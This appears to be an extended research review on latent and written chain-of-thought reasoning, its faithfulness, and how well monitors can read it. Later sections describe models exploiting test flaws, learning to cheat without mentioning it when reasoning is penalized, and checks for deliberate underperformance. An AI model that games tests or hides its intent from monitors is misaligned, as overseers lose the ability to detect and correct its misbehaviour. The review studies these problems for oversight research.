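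Even in mathematics, the latent mode did slightly worse than immediate answers in two of four comparisons, and its largest advantage over them was 5.9 points. Written reasoning beat the latent mode in all four, by 3.5 to 29.3 points.

Cui and colleagues found much the same when they added strong random noise to the final latent vector. Accuracy on ProsQA hardly changed for most methods. In mathematics, the Llama version of Coconut fell from about 34% to about 20%, whereas doing the same to a written token reduced accuracy almost to zero. CoLaR, which trains each latent vector to match an average of the vectors for several written tokens, did depend on its latent steps for both tasks. Cui and colleagues conclude that such close supervision discourages shortcuts but makes a vector less able to represent several possibilities.

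In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) removed all the latent steps from several GPT-2 models. They included a control that had the same staged training as Coconut but used learned filler tokens instead of fed-back vectors. They also trained a version of Coconut with 30% of the examples taken from other stages of training.

| Accuracy with latent steps or filler / without | ProsQA | Mathematics |
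|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% / 97.8% | 35.7% / 7.7% |
| Coconut with mixed stages | 96.0% / 91.8% | 30.8% / 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% / 80.0% | 41.8% / 25.6% |
| Filler control | 95.4% / 95.6% | 26.4% / 21.4% |

Without its latent steps, Coconut's accuracy in mathematics drops to 7.7%, well below the roughly 17% that GPT-2 reaches when trained to answer immediately. Part of the drop probably comes from testing the model in a situation that wasn't in its training, so the drop doesn't prove that Coconut needs its latent steps. The mixed-stage version improved without latent steps, perhaps because its training had included fully written solutions and it could go back to writing them.

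Aswal and colleagues also copied latent vectors from a run on one question into a run on another. On mathematics problems, copying all of them moved the output substantially towards the first question's answer, but on ProsQA it had almost no effect. They argue that researchers should measure how much latent steps influence an answer instead of asking whether a model uses them.

Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, erased one latent step at a time in models with up to 4 billion parameters. This changed 10% to 20% or more of mathematics answers in several models, but mostly less than 10% of answers to common-sense questions. A change to one step of written reasoning mainly affected the next step, whereas in latent reasoning the effect often skipped intermediate steps, sometimes going from an early step directly to the last. Translating each latent step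 into a sentence and reading the sentences in order could therefore mislead readers about how the model reached its answer.

### Whether readable patterns explain performance

Latent vectors often contain solution steps that people can read. Dilgren and Wiegreffe converted each vector into the ten vocabulary tokens it most resembled and searched them for the steps of a known solution. One problem involved three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudoku puzzles at 5 minutes each. Coconut's latent steps yielded 30, 40 and 70, the two subtotals and the answer. Across models, they could recover a complete correct solution for 65% to 93% of correct answers, but less often for wrong ones. They also searched for solutions without knowing the right one in advance, by changing the prompt and checking whether the decoded tokens changed as expected. This worked for most correct answers but only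 a minority of wrong ones. They conclude that current latent models mostly follow the expected steps.

*Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning* (Chang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) calls latent vectors faithful encodings of reasoning steps, but its evidence supports a resemblance between latent and written steps more than it supports faithfulness. A simple linear formula could convert latent vectors into close approximations of the vectors for written steps. However, removing every latent vector changed only 10.7% of answers. Adjusting a vector in the direction that favoured the right answer changed 24.1%, which shows that latent vectors can influence the answer but not that they normally determine it.

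Aswal and colleagues dispute this kind of inference because they found the same patterns in their controls. Numbers from the correct solution appeared more often in the filler control than in CODI, although the control was much less accurate. The control, which feeds no vectors back, also reproduced the pattern that Hao and colleagues had interpreted as parallel search. The mixed-stage Coconut showed the opposite pattern and still scored 96% on ProsQA.

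The two sets of findings are compatible. A model with filler tokens might calculate 30 and 40 in the vectors above those tokens and use both numbers. Finding the numbers there shows that the model can produce them without feeding vectors back, but not that they are irrelevant to the answer. A more direct test would be to change the encoded 40 to 50 in the puzzle example and see whether the answer changes from 70 to 80, much as Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California.

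### Monitoring with and without written reasoning

Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (August 2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, tested whether removing a model's written reasoning also removes the ability to monitor it. They trained four versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model: one with no reasoning, one with written reasoning, one using CODI, and one using SIM-CoT. SIM-CoT is CODI plus a decoder that learns to turn each latent vector back into a written step.

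Some prompts included a hint, which was a user's correct guess at the answer. A monitor had to identify when the model gave that answer only because of the hint. The researchers avoided wrong hints because the model would rarely give those answers by itself, so the hint's influence would be too easy to detect.

Some versions did not rely on hints at first, so Ferreira and colleagues trained all of them to use hints and saved copies during training. This let them compare monitors at different rates of hint use, measured as how much more often the model gave the hinted answer when the hint was present. The simplest monitor flagged every answer that matched the hint. The other monitors outperformed it in every version, and their advantage grew as hint use increased. By the end of training, CODI answered about 54% of mathematics problems correctly without a hint and 95% with one. The simplest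 monitor would flag nearly every answer, although the hint had changed fewer than half of them.

The table gives each monitor's score, averaged over the saved copies. The score is the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen case of hint reliance above a randomly chosen case without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The text monitors are language models trained on labelled examples, and the probe reads the vectors at the answer.

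| | Mathematics: visible text | Mathematics: decoded latent steps added | Mathematics: probe | Common sense: visible text | Common sense: decoded latent steps added | Common sense: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 0.87 | – | 0.91 | 0.71 | – | 0.94 |
| Written reasoning | 0.92 | – | 0.91 | 0.68 | – | 0.81 |
| CODI | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| SIM-CoT | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

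On mathematics problems, written reasoning helped the monitor, and decoding the latent steps recovered most of that benefit. When a hint had changed the model's answer, the answer contradicted the last written calculation 79% of the time, compared with 4% otherwise. Such contradictions were rarer on common-sense questions, because a model can write plausible support for almost any option. On those questions, a monitor that read the written reasoning did no better than monitors that saw only answers. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that monitorability depended more on the task and on access to the model's internals than on whether the reasoning was written or latent.

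Training latent steps to be translatable did not make SIM-CoT easier to monitor. On common-sense questions, its decoder produced nearly the same sentence whatever the question, such as "People generally have a vacation in a house". The output was readable English but did not show how the model chose its answer.

The test may also be easier than it looks. Because the hints were correct and the fully trained models nearly always followed them, the cases to detect were mostly questions the model would have got wrong without the hint. A monitor could do well just by judging which questions are hard for a small model, which is a different problem from detecting a plan to cause harm. This strategy would explain how the text monitor scored 0.87 in mathematics on the version with no reasoning, where it was given only the question, the hint and the answer.

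The probes did not always work on new material. On a second set of common-sense questions, the probe for SIM-CoT fell to 0.53, close to guessing. A probe also requires access to the model's vectors and labelled examples of the behaviour it should detect. Checking written reasoning can require neither, at least in mathematics, where an ordinary language model given only instructions scored about 0.88.

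## Training experiments on what readable reasoning costs

Readable reasoning can make a model easier to monitor, so developers need to know how much it reduces performance. The cleanest test would be to train two copies of a model identically, except for requiring one to write readable text. DeepSeek-AI ran one small experiment of this kind. The other evidence comes from training runs that changed several things at once, and from small models trained for a single task.

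### The reward for keeping to one language

R1-Zero may have mixed English with Chinese because its base model had learned mostly from text in those two languages. For its successor, R1, *DeepSeek-R1* describes an extra reward that discouraged mixing:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the reasoning

DeepSeek-AI calculated the fraction of words in the reasoning that were in the question's language and added it to the rest of the reward. For an English question, reasoning with nine English words in ten added 0.9, whether or not the words made sense.

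DeepSeek-AI tested how rewarding a model for reasoning in the right language affects its accuracy by training a 7-billion-parameter model with and without the reward. The share of words in the right language stayed stable with the reward but gradually fell without it. With the reward, accuracy was about the same on mathematics and slightly lower on programming.

This measurement is narrow. The model was about a hundredth of R1's size. It had already learned from readable examples, so the experiment measured the loss from keeping its reasoning readable rather than from making unreadable reasoning readable. Keeping to one language is also only part of legibility.

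It is unclear whether mixing languages generally helps. Xie and colleagues reported in 2025 that single-language responses were more accurate on logic problems than mixed-language ones. However, models may mix languages more often on hard problems, which could explain the difference even if mixing doesn't cause errors.

### What else changed between R1-Zero and R1

R1 differs from R1-Zero in much more than the language reward. DeepSeek-AI built it in four stages and tested the model after each.

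1. Dev1 was the base model after supervised fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions.
2. Dev2 added reinforcement learning, with rewards for right answers and for keeping to one language.
3. Dev3 came from fine-tuning on about 600,000 examples of reasoning and 200,000 of writing, translation and other tasks. DeepSeek-AI had removed reasoning with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code.
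4. R1 added more reinforcement learning, which also rewarded answers that people would find helpful and harmless.

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American school mathematics competition | 77.9% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| Chinese school mathematics competition | 88.1% | 58.0% | 73.9% | 77.3% | 78.8% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 75.8% | 66.1% | 70.7% | 71.2% | 71.5% |
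| Programming problems | 50.0% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Programming contest rating | 1,444 | 1,534 | 1,687 | 1,746 | 2,029 |
| Following instructions about format | 46.6% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |

The drop in accuracy from R1-Zero to Dev1 seems to support the claim by Kambhampati and colleagues that retraining R1-Zero on readable English made it less accurate, at least in mathematics and science. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the same work, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) attribute the drop to the small number of readable examples.

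But DeepSeek-AI trained Dev1 from the base model rather than from R1-Zero, so the comparison is between a model with 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning and one with none. The base model scored 15.6% on the American competition when R1-Zero's training began, and training on a few thousand readable examples raised that score by 43 percentage points.

The finished R1 beat R1-Zero on 15 of the 21 scores that DeepSeek-AI reports for both. If making the reasoning readable permanently lowered performance, the effect most likely shows up on the Chinese competition and the science questions, where R1-Zero kept a statistically significant lead. But R1's training on writing and general helpfulness could also explain those gaps, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

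R1 also took less computing to train, at 41,000 hours of processor time compared with 101,000 for R1-Zero. But R1's first training examples were rewritten versions of R1-Zero's solutions, so the lower figure doesn't mean that readable training takes less computing overall.

### How DeepSeek-AI made the reasoning sound human

DeepSeek-AI began the rewriting with R1-Zero's attempts at thousands of problems, keeping those that reached the right answer in a readable format. Human annotators turned some of them into a more natural, conversational style, a language model rewrote the rest to match, and people checked the results. R1-Zero had tended to write "we" or avoid pronouns, whereas R1 more often writes "I".

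DeepSeek-AI's commercial reason for this is that users find reasoning more engaging when it resembles first-person thought. It acknowledges that the style may lead users to trust the model too much, and that the vivid patterns mainly reflect the company's design choices. R1's conversational tone is therefore poor evidence about its computation. The annotators who produced that tone worked from finished text and could not see what R1-Zero had computed.

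DeepSeek-AI graded only the final summary for helpfulness, so as to interfere less with the reasoning, but graded both the reasoning and the summary for harmlessness. Korbak and colleagues warn that this kind of pressure could make reasoning less revealing to those monitoring it. DeepSeek-AI does not report whether this happened.

DeepSeek-AI argues that solutions written by people often leave out reflection and checking, so a model that copies them may learn less than one that explores. But it also reports that humanlike reasoning on everyday requests made the model better at interpreting them, including instructions about format. For this reasoning, it asked for short paragraphs, a conversational tone and an opening that worked out what the user needed. The model's format score rose from 72.0% to 78.1% at that stage of training, but the same stage added many other examples, which may have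 caused the improvement.

### Text that trains models well and text that people like

Bhambri and colleagues tested the trade-off more directly by comparing four kinds of reasoning text, both as training material and as explanations for people to read. The questions were about overlapping dates. One gives a list of facts about Morus Hasratyan, who worked at Haigazian University from 1965 to 1966, and asks who else employed Hasratyan during that time. The answer is the History Museum of Armenia, where Hasratyan worked from 1964 to 1975.

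The four kinds of text were DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on questions it had answered correctly, GPT-4o-mini's summaries of that reasoning, explanations that GPT-4o-mini wrote after the answer, and short texts that an algorithm generated. The algorithm's texts were correct by construction and named the type of overlap and the relevant fact.

The researchers fine-tuned two Llama and two Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Training on R1's reasoning produced the highest accuracy in all but the larger Qwen model. Training on the algorithm's texts produced the weakest results.

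People ranked the texts in almost the opposite order. A separate group of 25 people read five examples of each kind and rated them from 1 to 5. *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2025) gives the full ratings.

| Rating from 1 to 5 | R1's reasoning | Summary | Explanation | Algorithm's text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could anticipate the next steps | 3.48 | 4.45 | 4.29 | 4.82 |
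| Understood the reasoning | 3.46 | 4.55 | 4.27 | 4.56 |
| Could follow each step | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| Understood why the model reached its conclusion | 3.31 | 4.53 | 4.29 | 4.86 |
| Saw no major gaps | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Found it consistent with the facts given | 3.34 | 4.24 | 4.29 | 4.84 |
| Mental demand (lower is better) | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Effort (lower is better) | 4.54 | 2.39 | 2.17 | 2.86 |
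| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

The earlier paper gives both 100 and 125 as the number of participants, while the later one gives 100, which matches four groups of 25. Both papers call the ratings medians, but they are probably averages, because some aren't whole numbers and the median of 25 whole-number ratings must be. Bhambri and colleagues call the ratings about gaps and consistency "faithfulness", meaning faithfulness to the supplied facts.

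Bhambri and colleagues conclude that developers should choose reasoning text for its effect on the model and produce explanations for people separately. The result is useful for training small models, but it is weak evidence that readability itself reduces accuracy, because the texts also differed in length and content. In one example, R1's reasoning takes about 300 words to go through a person's jobs, compare the dates and rule out those that do not overlap, while the algorithm's 40-word text states only the relevant fact.

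A model trained on the longer text learns to write out the comparisons and can use them in later steps, while one trained on the shorter text has to make them within its layers. The accuracy gap may therefore come from how much of the computation each model writes out. A fairer test would compare models trained on orderly and rambling texts that have the same length and contain the same comparisons.

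The ratings also show that humanlike text is not always the most legible. People rated a stiff, repetitive template highest. They found R1's reasoning the hardest of the four to follow, even though DeepSeek-AI designed its conversational style, with openings such as "Hmm" and "Okay", for human readers.

### Training on reasoning that is wrong

Bhambri and colleagues also tested whether the training text has to be correct. They altered the algorithm's texts to name the wrong type of question and the wrong facts, but kept the final answers correct. For comparison, they trained other copies on the answers alone. They used the questions about dates, real web searches with supporting passages, and a set of simple reading exercises.

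| Accuracy after training on | Answers only | Correct text and answers | Incorrect text and right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates, Llama 1B | 44.7% | 39.6% | 45.6% |
| Dates, Qwen 1.7B | 60.3% | 52.9% | 63.9% |
| Dates, Llama 8B | 82.9% | 82.0% | 79.3% |
| Web searches, Llama 1B | 33.4% | 33.7% | 28.9% |
| Web searches, Qwen 1.7B | 3.4% | 26.3% | 20.3% |
| Reading exercises, Llama 1B | 96.5% | 94.4% | 86.2% |
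| Reading exercises, Qwen 1.7B | 97.9% | 94.4% | 95.2% |

Models trained on incorrect reasoning text did better than models trained on correct reasoning text in three of the seven comparisons. Bhambri and colleagues suggest that the models learned the structure of the text and ignored its meaning.

The answers-only column suggests a simpler reason: the models may not have needed the text, in which case its errors would not matter much. In five of the seven comparisons, leaving the text out worked better than including correct text. The text made a large difference only for Qwen on web searches, where correct text beat incorrect text by six points.

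The incorrect training also only partly worked. By the researchers' scoring, models trained on wrong facts still named the right ones in 57% to 75% of test cases on the date questions. A statistical test on two of these models found no significant link between correct text and correct answers. Bhambri and colleagues treat this as confirmation that the two are independent, but it means only that the test did not detect a link.

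The experiment gives good evidence of unfaithful text. On the reading exercises, one model trained on correct text gave a right answer after an incorrect text in about 72% of test cases, so the text was not the basis for those answers.

### Search records from the wrong maze

Checking reasoning written in ordinary language is difficult because people can interpret it in several ways. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, avoided this by training models on the records of A*, a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route through a grid. For each cell n that it reaches, A* computes

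f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the number of steps from the start and h is the distance to the goal if there were no walls. The algorithm keeps a list of cells to explore. It repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's open neighbours to the list, until it takes the goal itself.

Suppose the goal is at (8, 9) and the search reaches (5, 7) after four steps. The remaining distance is 3 + 2 = 5, so f is 4 + 5 = 9. The search records "create 5 7 c4 c5" when it adds the cell to the list, and a line beginning with "close" when it takes the cell. A program can replay the record and flag any illegal step, such as walking into a wall.

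The researchers trained models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes of 30 by 30 cells. Each training example contained a maze, a search record and a correct path, in that order. In the "swapped" condition, each search record came from a different maze, so it had the right format but was unrelated to the problem. One set of training mazes was generated with Wilson's algorithm, which produces mazes without loops, and another had randomly placed walls. The tests included three other types of maze.

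| Training mazes and records | Wilson | Kruskal (no loops) | Depth-first (no loops) | Caves | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson, no records | 10.0% | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, true records | 79.9% | 83.2% | 54.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wilson, swapped records | 83.3% | 85.0% | 52.6% | 11.7% | 0.2% |
| Random walls, true records | 40.8% | 44.6% | 19.9% | 62.1% | 56.2% |
| Random walls, swapped records | 45.8% | 51.0% | 29.0% | 95.4% | 89.1% |

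A path counted as correct if it reached the goal legally, even if it was not the shortest. When models trained on swapped records found a correct path, the record they wrote before it was never valid. They still usually did at least as well as models trained on true records. On these mazes, then, the record does not need to describe a search of the right maze to help.

The evidence does not show that a model trained on true records ignores them. When the model trained on true Wilson records solved a Wilson maze, its record was valid 97.7% of the time. Valmeekam and colleagues call validity an unreliable predictor because this figure is below 100%, but that is a demanding standard when one illegal step invalidates a record thousands of tokens long. In a separate test, the share of correct paths with valid records fell from 88% on problem lengths seen in training to 52% on the longest problems,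 while accuracy fell from 68% to 16%.

The two kinds of training may have taught different methods. A model trained on true records could learn to read the path from the record, so an error in the record would spoil the path. A model trained on swapped records would have to work out the path from the maze itself, using the record only as filler. This would explain why models trained on swapped records did better on unfamiliar mazes, where a model is more likely to make errors in its record.

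It would also fit another finding. When Valmeekam and colleagues swapped only some of the records, accuracy dipped, then recovered as the share swapped approached 100%. They infer that consistency matters more than meaning. Changing a record partway through and checking whether the path changes with it would show whether the models use different methods.

### What happened to the records under outcome rewards

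Valmeekam and colleagues then trained the models with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct paths. Of the two models trained on true records, the Wilson model's accuracy on its own type of maze rose from 80% to 90%, and about 98% of its correct paths still had valid records. The random-walls model's accuracy rose from 56% to 89%, but the share of its correct paths with valid records fell from 81% to 43%.

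Multiplying the unrounded figures gives the share of all test mazes with both a correct path and a valid record. For the random-walls model, this share fell from about 46% to 39%, while the share with a correct path but an invalid record rose from about 11% to 50%. The net gain in correct paths therefore came entirely from mazes whose records did not describe a legal search.

Sullivan and Koller proved that outcome rewards allow reasoning to drift in this way, and these runs show that such drift can happen but does not always. They also suggested that drift accompanies new behaviour. The difference between the models fits that suggestion, because the random-walls model had more to learn, but two models are too few to establish it.

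The length of a record was also a poor guide to a problem's difficulty. On Wilson mazes, the Wilson model wrote longer records when A* needed more steps, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but on mazes with random walls the correlation was 0.02. On 100 grids with no walls, where the route is trivial, the model solved five and often wrote until it ran out of space. A long record could therefore mean that a problem was unfamiliar rather than hard.

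### How far results on small models carry

Unlike leading language models, models trained from scratch on mazes begin without any language, so a token has only the meaning that maze training gives it. A language model already knows what words mean, so the reason Levy and colleagues give for a model to use words in their ordinary sense applies to it. Valmeekam and colleagues partly address this difference by fine-tuning Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, and report largely consistent results. This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to models trained from scratch, but Qwen3-8B is small and the task is narrow.

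A more basic limit is that swapping records cannot show how models reason on the harder tasks that concern Korbak and colleagues. A record copied from another maze cannot hold an intermediate result about the current one, and fine-tuning on swapped records does not train a model to hide one there. If a model does well anyway, the task did not require it to use the record as memory. Swapping records does show that a gain from extra text is not proof that the text's content was responsible.

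The evidence on how readable reasoning affects performance has a similar gap. The language reward affected one small model slightly, and the full-size R1 changed in too many ways for anyone to isolate the effect of readable text. A developer of a leading model could answer the question for that model by repeating the comparison at full size, with a broader measure of legibility than the share of words in one language.

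### Cases where human structure helps

Human examples can improve performance as well as limit it. The 43-point gain on the American mathematics competition after training on readable solutions may be one such case, but it is unclear how much the human style contributed.

As evidence that reasoning text need not be correct, Kambhampati and colleagues cite work by Dacheng Li and colleagues in which a model improved after learning from solutions full of incorrect mathematical operations. Li and colleagues concluded that only the structure of a demonstration matters, not its content. If so, a model may benefit from a well-organized solution even when the details are wrong.

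Researchers in computer vision have made models' internal computation more humanlike, not just their text. Muttenthaler and colleagues, in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations Across Abstraction Levels* (2025), observed that people organize concepts in levels from specific to general, and that vision models capture some of these levels poorly. They trained a teacher model to imitate human judgements of which images are alike, then used it to adjust the internal representations of existing vision models. The adjusted models matched human similarity judgements more closely, generalized better to new tasks, and performed better on images unlike those in their training data.

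This result is a counterexample to the idea that a computation works best in the form ordinary training gives it. The result may not extend to written reasoning on hard problems. People are very good at seeing which things belong together, so their judgements can supply structure that a vision model lacks. Human methods may have less to add in advanced mathematics or Go, where machines now find solutions that people missed.

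## What is seen in the reasoning of released models

Experiments on small models show what a training method can do to reasoning text, but to learn what full-size training has done, researchers have to read the reasoning of released models. Most of it is readable, though sometimes only with effort. The unreadable passages are harder to draw conclusions from than they first seemed, partly because some of the best-known ones probably came from a badly configured server.

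### Illegible passages

In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Jose reported passages of apparent nonsense inside otherwise sensible reasoning. Sullivan and Koller report that removing these passages considerably reduced accuracy, and infer that the passages were useful to the models and therefore legible to them. The step from useful to legible is doubtful, because Baherwani and colleagues found that even meaningless filler can help a model. A model may also do worse simply because someone has edited its text.

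Some of Jose's evidence came from giving DeepSeek-R1 100 graduate-level science questions, without the usual answer choices, and collecting three attempts at each. GPT-4o then scored the reasoning, giving higher scores to less legible text. R1's weights are public, so many companies run it on their own servers and sell access. Jose's requests went to one called Targon. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist later reran Jose's code through another company, Novita.

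| DeepSeek-R1 on the same questions | Targon (Jose's run) | Novita (rerun) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility score | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Texts scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Texts scoring 5 or more | 34.9% | 0.5% |
| Texts scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct answers | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The gibberish almost disappeared, and the answers improved, especially where Jose's texts had been worst. On questions whose three original texts averaged 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. As far as nostalgebraist could tell, both companies stored the model's weights at the same reduced precision, so the cause was probably some other fault in Targon's setup. DeepSeek's own service would have been the best standard for comparison, but it no longer offered R1.

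Jose found the rerun convincing and agreed that bad setups had distorted the results, leaving some of the paper's conclusions without good evidence. The grader had also given some high scores to text that was hard to follow but still legible. Jose thinks the results for Qwen models may depend less on the server, and that other findings may still hold, including signs that the models made some use of illegible text.

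The two researchers agree that gibberish could help a model more than writing nothing but less than readable reasoning would. The rerun provides evidence only about the comparison with readable reasoning, and that evidence is indirect because a faulty server could have caused both the gibberish and the wrong answers. In another of Jose's tests, with 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, legibility had very little overall correlation with correctness. More legible attempts were correct more often on many questions and less often on many others.

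A faulty outside server is less likely to explain the strange text in OpenAI's GPT-5. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, evaluated the model before its release and published some of its reasoning. Sullivan and Koller reproduce a passage in which stray quotation marks separate fragments such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", followed by "Now final code steps". Readers cannot tell what the fragments contributed. The passage is an extreme, hand-picked example, so it shows that such text occurs in a leading model but not how often. More typical passages from the same evaluation are clipped but understandable.

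Milder oddities also appear in what models write to users. Sullivan and Koller give an example in the style of Anthropic's Claude models, "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land", which means that only owners can merge. Users have responded with programs that translate this style into plain English, and by instructing models to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English for technical manuals. Someone who knows the subject can usually work out such sentences, and a monitor could still read them, though it would be slower.

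### Whether weaker models can follow stronger ones

Developers usually want a cheap, well-understood model to monitor a more capable one, so in practice it matters whether the weaker model can follow the stronger one's reasoning. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) test this in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* by giving a weaker model part of a stronger model's reasoning and having it complete the task. They call the benefit to the weaker model transfer utility. Across 84,000 reasoning texts from 12 models on three tasks, the highest-performing models and the most efficient ones produced the texts that helped least.

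One likely reason is that these models write down less. A model that can do five steps within its layers doesn't need to write them out, and a weaker model that receives only the result has to reconstruct them. If so, the text could be good English and still be of little use to a weaker model. Roytburg and colleagues define legibility as how thoroughly and precisely a text sets out what the model did, which is closer to what Emmons and colleagues call coverage than to ordinary readability. Like coverage, transfer utility does not measure faithfulness.

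Roytburg and colleagues found that transfer utility predicted how well weak monitors could verify reasoning in mathematics and logic, where each step follows from earlier ones. The relation was weaker for reasoning that depended on facts, probably because a monitor can check a calculation line by line but may lack the information to check a fact. They also tested open-source reward models, which score a model's output during training, and found that the scores did not track transfer utility. Developers who train with these reward models therefore cannot rely on them to keep reasoning useful to weaker readers.

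Some monitoring is easier than doing the monitored task. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that GPT-4o could effectively detect cheating on programming tasks by the more capable o3-mini by reading its reasoning, and that this could work far better than watching only its actions and outputs. A monitor can recognize a stated plan to fake a test result without being able to write the program. The findings by Roytburg and colleagues are more worrying for subtle errors, which a monitor can catch only by following the argument.

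### When a penalty reaches the reasoning

Because monitors can succeed at spotting cheating in a model's reasoning, developers may be tempted to penalize the model during training whenever a monitor detects it. But the model can avoid the penalty either by not cheating or by not mentioning the cheating in its reasoning.

An invented example shows how training can favour silence. A model makes 16 attempts at a programming task that it cannot do properly. Eight attempts fail and earn 0. The other eight exploit a flaw in the tests and earn 1, but six of these mention the trick in their reasoning and lose 0.5. DeepSeek-AI's scoring for R1-Zero, which compares each attempt with its group, would give these results:

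| Attempts | Reward | Score relative to the group |
|---|---|---|
| 2 that cheat without mentioning it | 1 | +1.98 |
| 6 that cheat and mention it | 0.5 | +0.54 |
| 8 that fail without cheating | 0 | −0.90 |

Training would make both kinds of cheating more common, especially silent cheating. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because some attempts use the trick but happen not to mention it, and the update makes similar texts more likely. The penalty makes the reasoning less faithful because it changes the words without removing the reason to cheat.

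OpenAI deliberately tested the effect of adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward. *CoT Monitoring* reports that light optimization pressure from the monitor can make models both more capable and better behaved. With enough pressure, however, the models learned to hide their intent, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in his commentary *The Most Forbidden Technique*. His rule is to train only on the final output and never on the method used to detect misbehaviour, because such training destroys the information the method was meant to provide.

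In the October 2026 safety report for its *Gemini 4 Argon* model, Google reported a similar effect after a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to written reasoning. Google estimated the effect from an existing small training run that was not part of any production model, and Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the run, solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, while hacking-related words became 61% less common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

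These percentages measure different things. If the 26% rise in telltale features is treated as a rise in shortcuts, a run that began with 100 shortcuts would have ended with 126. The number of silent shortcuts would have risen from about 11 to about 46, while the number mentioned at all would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The 61% drop in wording is much larger than the fall in mentioned shortcuts, possibly because the model wrote about many of them more briefly or in blander terms. A monitor that caught every mentioned shortcut and no others would have caught 89% of all shortcuts at the start and 64% at the end.

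Someone who looked only at the wording would have concluded that the model was cheating much less, when it was probably cheating more.

An accident is weaker evidence than a planned experiment, but Google could compare this one with a similar run in which the reasoning had been hidden from the penalty. In that run, the model's mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which makes the penalty a more likely cause of the difference than the rest of the training. But training runs can differ by chance, and two runs are too few to show how much of the gap was due to chance. The runs may also have differed in ways that Google did not intend. The incident is good evidence that an accidental penalty can make reasoning less revealing, but it is not a reliable basis for estimating how large the effect would be in a leading model.

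OpenAI has also disclosed that it accidentally graded the written reasoning in some training runs for released models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking. It found no clear loss of monitorability but could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* largely accepts this. The reviewer judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying the models that the accidental grading would otherwise have caused.

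The two companies' findings are compatible. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the strength of the pressure matters, and a penalty aimed directly at talk of shortcuts may do more harm than a grade that depends on many things. Both companies now try to avoid such training. Google's report, as Mowshowitz quotes it in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*, says the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. OpenAI has committed to putting no direct training pressure on the reasoning of its leading models, but its accidents show that it could break this commitment unintentionally.

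### How much an imperfect text helps a monitor

Reasoning that omits some influences can still expose misbehaviour that developers would otherwise miss. In METR's *Progress Report* (2025), an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning and detected many cases of cheating. The review also helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be deliberately underperforming on the tests. GPT-5's reasoning was still useful as evidence even though some passages, such as those about "ear illusions", were illegible.

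The evidence of cheating is stronger than the evidence against underperformance, which assumes that the model would have written about underperforming if it had done so. METR therefore also used what it calls an assurance checklist to ask OpenAI how it had trained the model. The answers made METR more confident that the results were not misleading. For a later model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR again combined test results and an analysis of the reasoning with OpenAI's statements about training pressures. Those statements matter because reasoning that never mentions cheating is much weaker evidence that the model didn't cheat if training has penalized such mentions.

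Google reports a similar experience with Argon. According to Mowshowitz's commentary, the model's reasoning is readable by default, and Google counts monitoring it among its most effective techniques. The model could often keep incriminating content out of its reasoning when it had an incentive to, but it then performed worse on hard tasks. This fits the claim by Korbak and colleagues that models need written reasoning most on hard problems.

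OpenAI measures monitorability by a monitor's recall, which is the share of actual misbehaviour that the monitor flags. It compares three monitors that all see the model's inputs. One also sees the reasoning, another sees the actions and outputs, and the third sees both. The third monitor could score highly even if the reasoning adds little. If, hypothetically, a monitor caught 90% of cases from actions and outputs alone and 92% with the reasoning added, the reasoning would have revealed only two more cases in every hundred. Recall also has to be considered alongside false alarms, since a monitor that flagged everything would have perfect recall.

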